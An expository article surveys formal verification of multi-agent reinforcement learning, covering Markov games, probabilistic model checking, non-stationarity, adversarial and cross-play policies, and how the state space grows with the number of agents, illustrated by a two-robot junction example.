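# Formal verification of multi-agent reinforcement learning: why several learning agents are harder to verify than one

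## What does it mean to verify a group of learned policies?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated property, for example that two robots collide with probability below 1%. Reinforcement learning is a way to obtain a controller without programming it by hand. An agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward. The policy is usually a neural network. A proof would be useful because nobody can tell from a large network's weights what it will do in every situation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or drones, learn and act in the same environment, each with its own policy.

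Researchers who combine reinforcement learning with formal verification have tended to regard the multi-agent case as underdeveloped. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) credited the combination of learning and verification with significant progress, but described settings with several learning agents as "comparatively less explored and understood". *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) listed verifying controllers from multi-agent reinforcement learning as work still to be done. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) called existing approaches inadequate for learned agents that move in turns. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini,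 2026) still counts multi-agent systems among the open challenges.

A problem can be "less explored" because it is hard or because few people have worked on it. El Mqirmi and colleagues argue that verifying several learning agents is hard because the number of states explodes as agents join and because many learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to settle on a solution once several agents learn at the same time. Whether these reasons hold up depends on what a proof about learned policies covers, which requires some definitions.

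### One agent, then several

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple

$$(S, A, P, R, \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ gives the reward for each such step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \leq \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state $s$. A deterministic policy gives probability 1 to a single action in each state.

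People who verify policies use almost the same object. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) adds an initial state and a labelling function, which marks each state with the facts that hold in it, such as "collision" or "goal". The reward stays in the tuple for training, but verification doesn't use it. A reward function can penalise collisions, but it only trades them off against progress, so a fast policy that occasionally crashes may collect more reward than a slow one that never does. A separate language is needed to express a requirement such as "at most one run in a hundred ends in a crash".

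With several agents the model becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game:

$$(\mathcal{N}, S, \{A^i\}_{i \in \mathcal{N}}, P, \{R^i\}_{i \in \mathcal{N}}, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, and each agent $i$ has its own actions $A^i$ and its own reward $R^i$. The important change is in $P$. The next state now depends on the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$, one action from each agent, chosen simultaneously. The policies of all agents taken together form the joint policy, which Zhang and colleagues write as a product:

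$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

The product means that, given the state, the agents draw their actions independently. Parker notes that his "concurrent stochastic games" are what the learning community calls Markov games.

A very small Markov game illustrates most of what follows. Robots A and B meet ten times at a single-lane junction. At each meeting, they simultaneously choose "go" or "wait", and if both go, they collide and the run ends. Suppose A has learned to always go, while B has learned to go with probability 0.001, independently at each meeting, and otherwise wait. The state only needs to record how many meetings have passed and whether the robots have collided, which gives eleven states without a collision and one with a collision.

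Both robots in this game observe the full state, which real agents rarely do. A drone receives only its own camera image and perhaps a few messages from its neighbours. The usual model for teams that share a single reward is the decentralised partially observable MDP, described in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024). This model adds to the game a set of possible observations for each agent and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations. Since one observation may not reveal the state, an agent's policy generally maps its whole history of observations and actions to its next action.

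Most of these teams learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm may use any information during training, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of this approach, and he takes it to cover any learning that uses information unavailable at execution.

A verifier must check a set of separate policies. None of them observes the state used to define the property, and many have memory. A tool that assumes memoryless policies can handle an agent with memory only if the modeller adds the memory's contents to the state. Recurrent neural networks store their memory as a vector of numbers, and Marzari and colleagues point out that only some of these vectors can arise from a real history. A method that cannot identify which ones will report violations in situations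 that never occur.

### Fixing the policies

The probability of a collision in a Markov game depends on the agents' joint policy. Fixing every agent's policy removes the choices and leaves the induced Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one probability distribution over next states.

For one agent the construction is a weighted average. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work through a case with four states. In the first of them the action "up" leads to the second state with probability 0.2, and the trained policy picks "up" with probability 0.3. The other action the policy uses there does not lead to the second state, so the chain moves to it with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With $N$ agents the same average runs over joint actions:

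$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} P(s' \mid s, a) \prod_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives this formula for two players. It also notes that fixing only one player's policy leaves an MDP for the other. The MDP yields a range of probabilities rather than a single one, from the lowest to the highest that any policy of the free player can bring about.

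Verifying a trained policy can give a very different result from verifying the environment with no policy fixed. In one of Gross and Spieker's test environments, an agent on a grid has to avoid two moving obstacles. Under the trained policy, the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84. With no policy fixed, the same check gave 1.0, which must be the probability under the worst choice of actions, since the trained policy does better.

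In the junction game both policies are fixed, and the chain is easy to write down. From any collision-free state the robots crash at the next meeting with probability 1 × 0.001, because A goes for certain and B goes once in a thousand times. Otherwise they move on to the following meeting. They survive all ten with probability $0.999^{10}$, so the collision probability is

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.00996,$$

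or about 0.996%. A limit of 1% holds, with less than 0.005 of a percentage point to spare.

### What goes in and what comes out

A verifier for learned policies takes as input a model of the environment, the policies, and a property to check. Someone has to supply the model, often as a short program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. The verifier's proofs apply only to that model. If a real road junction is icy and the modelled one is not, a proof doesn't show that the policies satisfy the property on the real junction.

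The policies need no translation as long as the tool can query them. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross uses, starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state until it finds no more. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability on the finished chain. The number of layers and neurons hardly affects how hard verification is, because the tool only uses the network's outputs, but the number of reachable states affects it a great deal. The method of Gross and Spieker, which works the same way for policies that act at random, also needs states and actions to be discrete.

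Replacing a random policy with its most probable action in each state can change the verification result. Gross and Spieker compared their method with an older shortcut that makes this replacement. They used an environment modelled on the game Crazy Climber, in which a climber must dodge falling objects. The shortcut built 8,192 states and returned a collision probability of 0, while the full check of the same trained policy built 40,960 states and returned 1. This is probably because the property had no time limit, so a policy that keeps some small chance of a fatal move will eventually make that move. The same problem arises with Robot B. Its most probable action is always "wait", so the shortcut would report that the robots never collide, even though they collide with probability 1 over an unlimited number of meetings.

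The property is a formula in a logic about time. The two common choices are PCTL, which states the probabilities of events, and LTL, which states what must hold along every run. In PCTL the limit for the junction reads

$$P_{\le 0.01}(\Diamond\, \mathit{collision}).$$

The diamond means "eventually", so the formula requires that the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "collision" be at most 0.01. A natural LTL property for the same robots is

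$$\Box\, \neg \mathit{collision}.$$

The box means "always" and the hook means "not", so the formula holds if no collision occurs at any moment in any run. The joint policy of A and B satisfies the PCTL property but violates the LTL one, because some runs contain a collision. Which property a designer should require depends on the application. No pair of policies can satisfy the LTL property if both keep a positive chance of going, however small.

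Verifying a team also requires specifying whether each property applies to the whole group or to particular agents, a distinction that is unnecessary with a single agent. In the test case of El Mqirmi and colleagues, three robots collect flags in a building watched by cameras. One constraint requires the probability that all three get caught to be below 0.15. Another sets the same limit for robot 1 alone, as a designer might for the most valuable machine, and a third allows robots 2 and 3 up to 0.3 each.

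Verification ideally produces a proof if the property holds and a counterexample if it does not. The form of the counterexample depends on the logic. A single run, such as one where B goes at the first meeting and a crash follows, is enough to refute an LTL property. No single run refutes a probability limit, because the limit tolerates some crashes. If the limit at the junction were 0.5%, a counterexample would have to be a set of runs whose total probability exceeds 0.5%. The six runs that crash at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth meeting would be enough, with a total of about 0.599%. The first five total only 0.499%.

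The third possible answer is "unknown". Many verifiers compute bounds that are certain to contain the true value instead of calculating it exactly. If the bounds on the collision probability are 0.8% and 1.3%, the verifier has neither proved nor refuted the 1% limit. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual remedy for neural networks, which is to split the set of inputs into smaller pieces and compute tighter bounds for each. This works, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

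### One decision or a whole run

Much of what this field calls verification concerns a single decision. Given a set of inputs to the network and a set of forbidden outputs, the verifier checks whether any of the inputs produces one of the outputs. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that reads a distance sensor and can drive forward, left or right. The verifier takes the reading for an obstacle straight ahead, includes every reading that differs from it by no more than the sensor noise, and tries to prove that "forward" never gets the highest score. The proof does not involve the environment. Their table of tools shows that this is the most mature branch of the field, and general-purpose verifiers for neural networks can do it without modification.

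A check of whole runs determines whether the policy and the environment together can ever reach a bad state, or how likely they are to reach one. It has to account for how each action affects the situations the policy faces later. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still fail over a long horizon as small errors compound. In the junction example, the risk at any one meeting is 0.1%, well below a 1% limit, but over ten meetings it adds up to nearly 1%.

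Good scores on single decisions can also mislead in a less obvious way. In one run of an experiment by Gross, a large language model edited the weights of a policy network to make it agree with a list of optimal actions. The edit raised agreement to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves, and restoring it took a round of feedback from the model checker. An average over states cannot show whether a policy is safe, because the few states in which it errs may be the ones that matter for safety.

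If robots A and B both choose "go" and collide, the mistake is the combination of their actions, not either action alone, and neither network outputs that combination. A property such as "no collision" therefore belongs to the joint policy and its runs. A certificate for one network's outputs helps establish such a property only alongside an argument about what the other agent does.

### A sound proof or a statistical guarantee

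A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. The calculation for the junction is sound because it accounts for every possible run. Storm's calculations are also sound, up to a small numerical error. The alternative is simulation. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes running the system a finite number of times, counting how often the property held, and using a hypothesis test to decide whether the sample is good enough evidence that the system meets its specification. The conclusion has a confidence level, say 95%, and a known chance of being wrong.

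Verification results can involve two kinds of probability, which are easy to confuse. "The robots collide with probability at most 1%" is a statement about the robots, and a sound method can prove it with certainty. "With 95% confidence, the robots collide with probability at most 1%" adds a second probability, which concerns the sample, since another sample might have led to a different verdict. The difference matters when failures are rare. If each meeting independently has a 0.1% chance of a collision, someone who simulates the ten meetings a hundred times has about a 37% chance of seeing no collision at all ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$), and might conclude that the robots do not crash.

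Simulation, however, does not need to build the chain, so it can handle systems with too many states to enumerate, and Legay and Delahaye recommend it for its efficiency and simplicity. But it can miss rare faulty behaviour. Parker regards the ability to find such behaviour, or to prove that there is none, as the traditional strength of exhaustive analysis, and he thinks that additional players strengthen the case for it. He gives the example of a protocol for managing energy use, in which exhaustive analysis exposed weaknesses that arise when some participants behave selfishly.

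One result may contain both kinds of guarantee, and it matters which kind applies to which part. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, study teams of five to seven simulated drones under the same PCTL limit as the junction, a collision probability of at most 1%. They could not verify the neural policies directly, so they trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the networks. They then ran the model checker on the trees and got a collision probability of 0.3%. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases, so a proof about the trees does not automatically apply to the networks.

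To close the gap, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks, so the evidence for the networks that would fly the drones is statistical. They found that the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 of a percentage point. That limit on the difference is twice the 0.3% collision probability, but even an increase of that size would leave the total at 0.9%, under the safety limit. The model-checked result also relies on sampling, because the behaviour of neighbouring drones in the model comes from 1,000 simulated runs. The 0.3% is the sum of the collision probabilities of all pairs of drones, so it is an upper bound on the probability of any collision, as long as the figures for the pairs are correct.

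## What does non-stationarity do to a proof?

The 1% limit at the junction holds for one pair of policies, in which A always goes and B goes once in a thousand times. If B starts to behave differently, the risk of a collision changes, even though A and the junction are the same. This is non-stationarity, which Zhang and colleagues call the best-known issue in multi-agent reinforcement learning. It causes learning algorithms a lot of trouble, but it undermines a proof only if someone changes a policy after the check, or if the verifier never had all the policies.

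### The environment one agent faces

Fixing every policy except agent $i$'s leaves an MDP for agent $i$, as in the two-player case. Its transition probabilities are an average over what the others might do:

$$P^i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}).$$

The superscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$", so $a^{-i}$ is one combination of the other agents' actions, and $\pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that they choose it in state $s$. $P$ on the right depends only on the rules of the game, which stay the same, but $P^i$ on the left also depends on the other agents' policies, so it can change whenever one of those policies changes.

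When B's probability of going rises from 0.001 to 0.05, so does the probability that A's "go" leads to a collision. For A, the effect is the same as if the junction itself had become fifty times as dangerous.

During training all the agents update their policies at once, so each agent's transition probabilities $P^i$ keep changing. Standard convergence proofs for a single learning agent assume that these probabilities are fixed, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails with several learners. One way to recover some theory is to measure how much each agent's problem changes. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) treats that problem as an MDP that varies over time, with a "variation budget" for the total change in rewards and transition probabilities over training.

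### Frozen policies are stationary

If every policy is fixed, the average in the formula is fixed too. The induced Markov chain then has the same transition probabilities at every step, and a model checker can treat it like any other chain. This remains true if the policies choose actions at random, or if they have memory and the state includes it. A chain for ten frozen networks may be far too large to build, but it is still stationary.

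Learning algorithms may never settle, which makes it harder to find a good joint policy but not to check one that training has already produced. Discussions of multi-agent verification often miss this distinction. El Mqirmi and colleagues, for example, partly attribute the difficulty of verification to the possibility that learning never settles.

Freezing is also realistic. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) notes that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. If one developer makes all the agents in a system and follows this practice, non-stationarity is no obstacle to verifying them.

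### When the other agents change

The practice fails in several situations. A designer may need a guarantee during training, because the robots learn on a real factory floor. Each update then produces a new joint policy, and a proof about the previous one may no longer apply. One response is a shield, which blocks dangerous actions whatever the current policies are. Agents may also go on learning after deployment, which has the same effect more slowly. An operator may retrain or replace only one agent. Or the agents may meet partners that the verifier has never had access to, such as another company's vehicles, so there is no $\pi^{-i}$ to put into the formula.

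Retraining a single agent can do a lot of damage. Suppose B's operator finds it too timid and retrains it, and the new B goes with probability 0.05 at each meeting. The probability of a collision in ten meetings becomes

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.401.$$

The figure has risen from 0.996% to about 40%. A's network weights have not changed, so any certificate about A's individual decisions is still valid. The old proof is also still correct, but only for the pair of robots as it was before the change.

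Marzari and colleagues list non-stationarity among the open challenges and ask whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the closed loop of policy and environment, or to a set of environments. At the junction, a guarantee about A's policy alone cannot limit collisions, and one about the pair no longer holds once B changes. A guarantee about a set of environments could cover, for example, every B whose probability of going never exceeds 0.001, whatever has happened before. The collision probability is then at most 0.996% for every B in the set, and an operator who retrains B only has to check that the new version is still in it. The difficulty is choosing the set, because if it contains every possible B, the worst case is a robot that always goes, and the collision probability is 1.

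### Waiting for learning to settle

The policies of independent learners, each of which treats the others as part of a fixed environment, may never stop changing. Waiting for the policies to settle before verifying them may therefore not work.

The simplest example is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A jammer and a radio transmitter choosing between two channels play the same game, since the message is lost if both pick the same channel. Let $p$ be the probability that the jammer picks channel 1 and $q$ the probability that the transmitter does. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the jammer's expected reward is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and the transmitter's is the negative of that. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a joint policy from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone, is $p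 = q = 1/2$.

Now let both players learn by taking small steps in whatever direction increases their own reward. Write $x = p - 1/2$ and $y = q - 1/2$ for the distances from equilibrium. The jammer's reward is then $4xy$, and with step size $\eta$ the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + 4\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4\eta x.$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2 + y^2$, by $1 + 16\eta^2$. This factor is greater than 1 for any positive step size $\eta$, so the players spiral outwards. They would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance only if the steps were infinitely small. At $\eta = 0.05$ the factor is 1.04, and players who start 0.1 from equilibrium are 0.4 away after about 71 steps. *Agentic Markets* (2025) plots a spiral of this kind for the same step size.

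The probability of losing the message is $1/2 + 2xy$. On a circle of radius 0.4, it varies between 0.34 and 0.66, so a safety property that limits it to 0.6 holds for part of each lap and fails for the rest. The average over a full lap is exactly one half, so an engineer who looked only at the long-run average would think the system had settled down.

Players can also cycle when they set their probabilities indirectly. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) finds a cycle in matching pennies for softmax policies, which turn adjustable scores into probabilities. If one player learns faster than the other, the cycle stretches but the equilibrium does not move. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019), the players adjust parameters that determine their strategies indirectly, which is closer to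 training a neural network. From suitable starting points, they still behave like an ideal pendulum that never comes to rest.

Some learners do converge. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if the strategies of two gradient learners converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Changing what the players can remember may also help them converge. In *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024), only one of the two players has a memory, and in matching pennies one player's strategy then reaches the equilibrium from any starting point. But *Agentic Markets* cites a 2003 result by Hart and Mas-Colell that in some games, no "uncoupled" learning process, in which learners ignore each other's rewards, converges to the Nash equilibrium.

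A designer can still stop the training at any point on the circle, freeze both policies, and verify them. But training that doesn't converge has no natural end point where the policies stop changing, so if learning continues, a proof about today's policies is weak evidence about next week's.

### How far a proof stretches

If the other agents change only slightly, an old proof may still be useful. How useful depends on the size of the change, measured by total variation distance. In a given state, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. For B's old and new policies, it is 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049.

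Suppose a team has $n$ agents. Agent $i$ keeps its policy, and each of the other $n-1$ agents shifts by at most $d$ in every state. Imagine running the old team and the new team side by side from the same starting state, using shared random numbers so that the two runs agree as often as possible. Probability theorists call this a coupling. In any one step, each changed agent can pick the same action in both runs with probability at least $1-d$. The chance that at least one of the $n-1$ agents picks different actions is therefore at most $(n-1)d$. If all the actions agree, both runs can move to the same next state. So the chance that the runs have separated at any point within $H$ steps is at most $H(n-1)d$. Runs that have not separated either both fail or both succeed, which gives

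$$\left| \Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(\text{failure}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(\text{failure}) \right| \le H(n-1)d.$$

At the junction, $H = 10$, $n = 2$ and $d = 0.049$, so the bound is 0.49. The actual change is about 0.39. Multiplying the chances of staying together, instead of adding the chances of separating, gives the slightly sharper bound $1 - (1-d)^{H(n-1)}$, which is 0.395 here. The actual change is therefore close to the worst case that this bound allows.

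Similar sums appear in the theory of multi-agent training. The proofs in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) bound the change in the transition probabilities by the sum of the changes in all the agents' policies. (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common training algorithm that keeps each update small.) *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) proves a bound on how much a group of changing agents can disturb the other agents' objectives. This bound depends on how much the other agents' rewards can fluctuate and on the sum of the policy changes within the group, so many small changes can add up to a large disturbance.

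In practice, the coupling bound allows only very small policy changes. The original junction proof had a margin of about 0.000045 below the 1% limit. Spread over ten steps, that margin lets B's probability of going shift by only about 0.0000045 before the bound can no longer guarantee the limit. A team of ten agents that runs for 1,000 steps with a larger margin of half a percentage point would still need $d$ below 0.0000006. The problem is worse for deterministic policies, because changing the action in even one state makes $d$ equal to 1.

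For deterministic policies, a different version of the argument is more useful. The old and new runs are identical until they reach a state where some agent's action has changed, so the failure probability shifts by at most the probability that the old team reaches such a state. A model checker can compute that probability on the old chain. If retraining changed only what B does in a corner of the warehouse that it almost never visits, the old guarantee weakens only slightly.

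### Putting the learners into the state

A verifier who knows exactly how the agents learn can remove non-stationarity altogether. The trick is to enlarge the state so that it contains everything that determines the agents' current policies. For agents with parameters $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^n$, the new state is

$$\tilde{s} = (s, \theta^1, \dots, \theta^n).$$

The parameters determine the action probabilities, the rules of the game determine the next $s$, and the learning algorithm determines the next parameters. None of these three rules changes over time, so the enlarged system is an ordinary Markov chain in which policy changes are moves between states. The same method works for an agent with frozen weights that adapts to its partners by remembering what they did, if the state includes that memory.

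The cost is size. Suppose B keeps learning on the job, and its only parameter is its probability of going, which it stores as an eight-bit number. Eight bits have 256 settings, and the junction had 12 states, so the enlarged chain has at most 12 × 256 = 3,072 states. A model checker can handle that easily. Now suppose that B instead stores a table of 500 eight-bit entries, which is still tiny by the standards of machine learning. The table has

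$$256^{500} = 2^{4000} \approx 10^{1204}$$

possible settings. The board game Go, for comparison, has about $10^{172}$ possible states. If both robots learn with tables of this size, the exponent doubles.

Only some of these settings are reachable within a short time. If each step has four possible outcomes, a learner that starts from known parameters can be in at most $4^{10}$, or about a million, situations after ten steps. After fifty steps, the limit is about $10^{30}$. It may therefore be possible to verify a short burst of learning exactly, but not weeks of learning after deployment, unless there is some way to shrink the model. Non-stationarity and the size of the state space are linked problems in these systems, because a verifier can remove the non-stationarity by enlarging the state space.

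This approach also requires the learning algorithm and its starting point, and the verifier has neither for someone else's robot. The coupling bound does not help either, since a policy from a separate training run may choose a different action in every state. Experiments are then needed to find out how well an agent's behaviour carries over to new agents.

### New opponents

Gleave and colleagues ran such an experiment with simulated robots. They took policies that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns against copies or earlier versions of its opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. They froze the runner's policy, so that the blocker faced an ordinary single-agent MDP, and trained a new blocker to exploit the runner's fixed policy. This took less than 3% as many time steps as training the original policies.

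The normal blocker won 47% of the games, while the new, adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. The cause was what the runner observed. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, it won 99% of the games against the same adversary. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, and the adversary had to search for the weakness.

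Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had.

Those robots were not very good at their games, so more capable agents might be safer. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They again kept the victim's policy fixed, and they trained an adversary against it using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The same adversary loses to human amateurs, so KataGo's victories over strong opponents did not imply that it was safe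 even against weak ones.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three attempts to defend against the attack. In the first, KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the training data. The original adversary won no games against one of the resulting versions, but after further training it won 92%. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A new adversary beat the final program in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and the new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

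Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy. That fits the formal account, because a fixed attacker makes the defender's environment stationary. But the defences failed against attackers that could still adapt.

With more than two agents, the attacker does not have to be the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks made through neutral third parties in the same environment. One existing defence had no effect on such attacks. Another, based on adversarial retraining, worked only with one victim and one adversary in a zero-sum game, and only if the defender knew the attacker's agent in advance.

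### New partners

Hostile opponents are a harsher test than most warehouse robots will face, but cooperative agents can also fail with new partners. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They looked for partners that would expose weaknesses in a trained cook, but a partner trained only to lower the score learns to sabotage the kitchen, which no cook could overcome. So they accepted only "rational" partners, whose policy is the best possible response to at least one policy the other cook could have. In a small kitchen, one cook scored 240 with its training partner but 4.6 with a rational one, because it had learned to expect that they would move around each other clockwise and the new partner went anticlockwise.

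Lauffer and colleagues also developed a training method that uses such partners to find and repair weaknesses. In the more complicated kitchens, agents trained this way scored much higher than self-play agents when paired with partners from other training runs.

Researchers call the general problem zero-shot coordination, and they usually measure it by cross-play. They train several teams separately, mix their members, and compare the mixed teams' average score with that of the original teams. A large gap means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions, like the clockwise rule. According to *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), earlier work found agents that won 100% of games with their own partners and 0% with new ones.

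The same paper nevertheless reports that agents trained with independent PPO coordinated well with new teammates in HeMAC, an environment for teams of dissimilar agents. Rotating partners during training gave similar results. So large gaps are not inevitable, and they seem to depend on how much a task allows incompatible conventions.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. The usual remedy is to train with a wide variety of partners, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that this often fails to generalise reliably. They report better results from blocking off parts of the state space during training, which exposes the agents to more kinds of imperfect partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to vary partners and environments together did not perform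 well with standard models. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents read each other's attention so that they can agree on a convention during the run.

The most encouraging result is for agents whose developers agree on a training method but write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used the cooperative game Yokai to test Other-Play, a method designed to stop agents from adopting arbitrary conventions. They created 22 variants of the training program, discarded the 11 whose agents played poorly even with the partners they had trained with, and teamed up separately trained agents from the rest. These teams scored an average of 4.89 when both agents came from the same variant and 4.85 when they came from different ones, a difference well within the statistical error.

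Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, one training method and one underlying algorithm. Their scores are also averages over many teams, and an average can stay the same while one pair does badly. An operator who needs a 1% limit on collisions would still have to verify each new team, or prove the limit for a set of partners and check that every newcomer belongs to it.

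## How does the state space grow with the number of agents?

A team with frozen policies is stationary, but it may still be too large to check. Each added agent multiplies the number of states, because each of its own states can occur with every state of the rest of the team.

A robot on a 10 by 10 grid can be in any of 100 cells and has five actions, since it can stay where it is or move one cell in any of four directions. A team of $n$ such robots therefore has $100^n$ joint states and $5^n$ joint actions.

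| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Memory at eight bytes per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 800 bytes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 80 kB |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 125 | 8 MB |
| 5 | $10^{10}$ | 3,125 | 80 GB |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 9,765,625 | 800 million TB |

A model checker that lists states must store at least one number for each state, the probability of failure from there. For five robots, these probabilities take 80 GB, not counting transitions, and a sixth robot would multiply that by 100. If no policy is fixed, the checker also needs an entry for every pair of state and joint action, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$ entries. Merging all the collision states into one hardly helps, since about 9 billion of the 10 billion states have no two robots in the same cell.

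Agents that share part of their surroundings add fewer states. In the flag-collection task of El Mqirmi and colleagues, one robot gives about 15,000 states and three give about 820 million. Cubing 15,000 would give 3.4 trillion, roughly 4,000 times too many, because it would give each robot its own set of flags. There are only six flags, which the robots share, and each is either collected or not, so they have $2^6 = 64$ combinations however many robots there are. Both published counts fit the formula

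$$64 \times 234^n,$$

where 234 is roughly the number of situations one robot can be in, leaving the flags aside. Each new robot multiplies the count by about 234 instead of 15,000. This is still exponential growth, and a fourth robot would bring the total to about 190 billion.

A system with many agents always has many parts, but the same growth occurs when a single learner controls many parts. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained one agent to maintain three bridges, each with a condition rating on a ten-point scale and four possible maintenance actions. Each additional bridge multiplies the combinations of ratings by ten and the joint actions by four. One central controller for ten robots on the grid would face the same $10^{20}$ states as ten separate agents.

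### Possible states, reachable states and network inputs

The figure $100^n$ counts possible states, meaning every combination of values the variables can take. Checking frozen policies only requires the reachable states, which are those that can occur from the starting point. If five robots start in known cells, move without error and follow deterministic policies, only one run is possible, and in 200 steps it visits at most 201 of the ten billion states.

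Gross measured this difference in a game where agents take turns choosing between a safer and a riskier gamble. On a computer with 16 GB of memory, he could check the whole model for up to 23 agents, which gave 100,663,296 states. With 24 agents, the computer ran out of memory. Once he fixed the trained policies, the model had only 50 reachable states for 25 agents and 100 reachable states for 100 agents. The time to query the networks then became the limit, rising from 5 seconds for 25 agents to 296 seconds for 100.

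Each of the 23 agents multiplied the number of states by only about 2.2 on average. On the grid the factor is 100, so four robots would already produce the same total of about $10^8$ states. A report that a tool "handles 100 agents" is therefore not very informative without the number of reachable states.

Gross found a similar gap in a simplified Pokémon battle. For an endgame with 20 hit points, the model with no policies fixed had 31.5 million states and ran out of memory, while fixing the trained policies left 6,720 reachable states. For a full battle starting at 100 hit points, even the check with fixed policies did not finish within 24 hours.

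These savings partly depend on Gross's method always taking a random policy's most probable action, the same shortcut that hid the climber's collisions. Neural policies that choose at random usually give every action a positive probability. When they do, fixing the policies rules out no states, because every state that some sequence of actions can reach remains reachable.

Randomness in the environment can have the same effect. *COOL-MC* (2022), which introduced the tool, describes a collision-avoidance task on a slippery 10 by 10 grid. Fixing the trained policy cut the transitions from 118.6 million to 29.3 million. But about a million of the original 1.08 million states remained, probably because random events can lead to almost every state whatever the policy does.

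Farooq and Iqbal report the largest gap between possible and reachable states. They count about $8.8 \times 10^{15}$ possible states for a pair of drones, but only about 160,000 reachable ones. The reachable count looks too low. It equals the number of ways to place two drones on their 20 by 20 grid, so it doesn't allow for the same positions occurring with different velocities, messages or captured targets. The paper also lists fewer reachable states for a team of three, 142,000, than for a pair. But even if the true number were a thousand times higher, the pair could reach fewer than one in ten million of its possible states.

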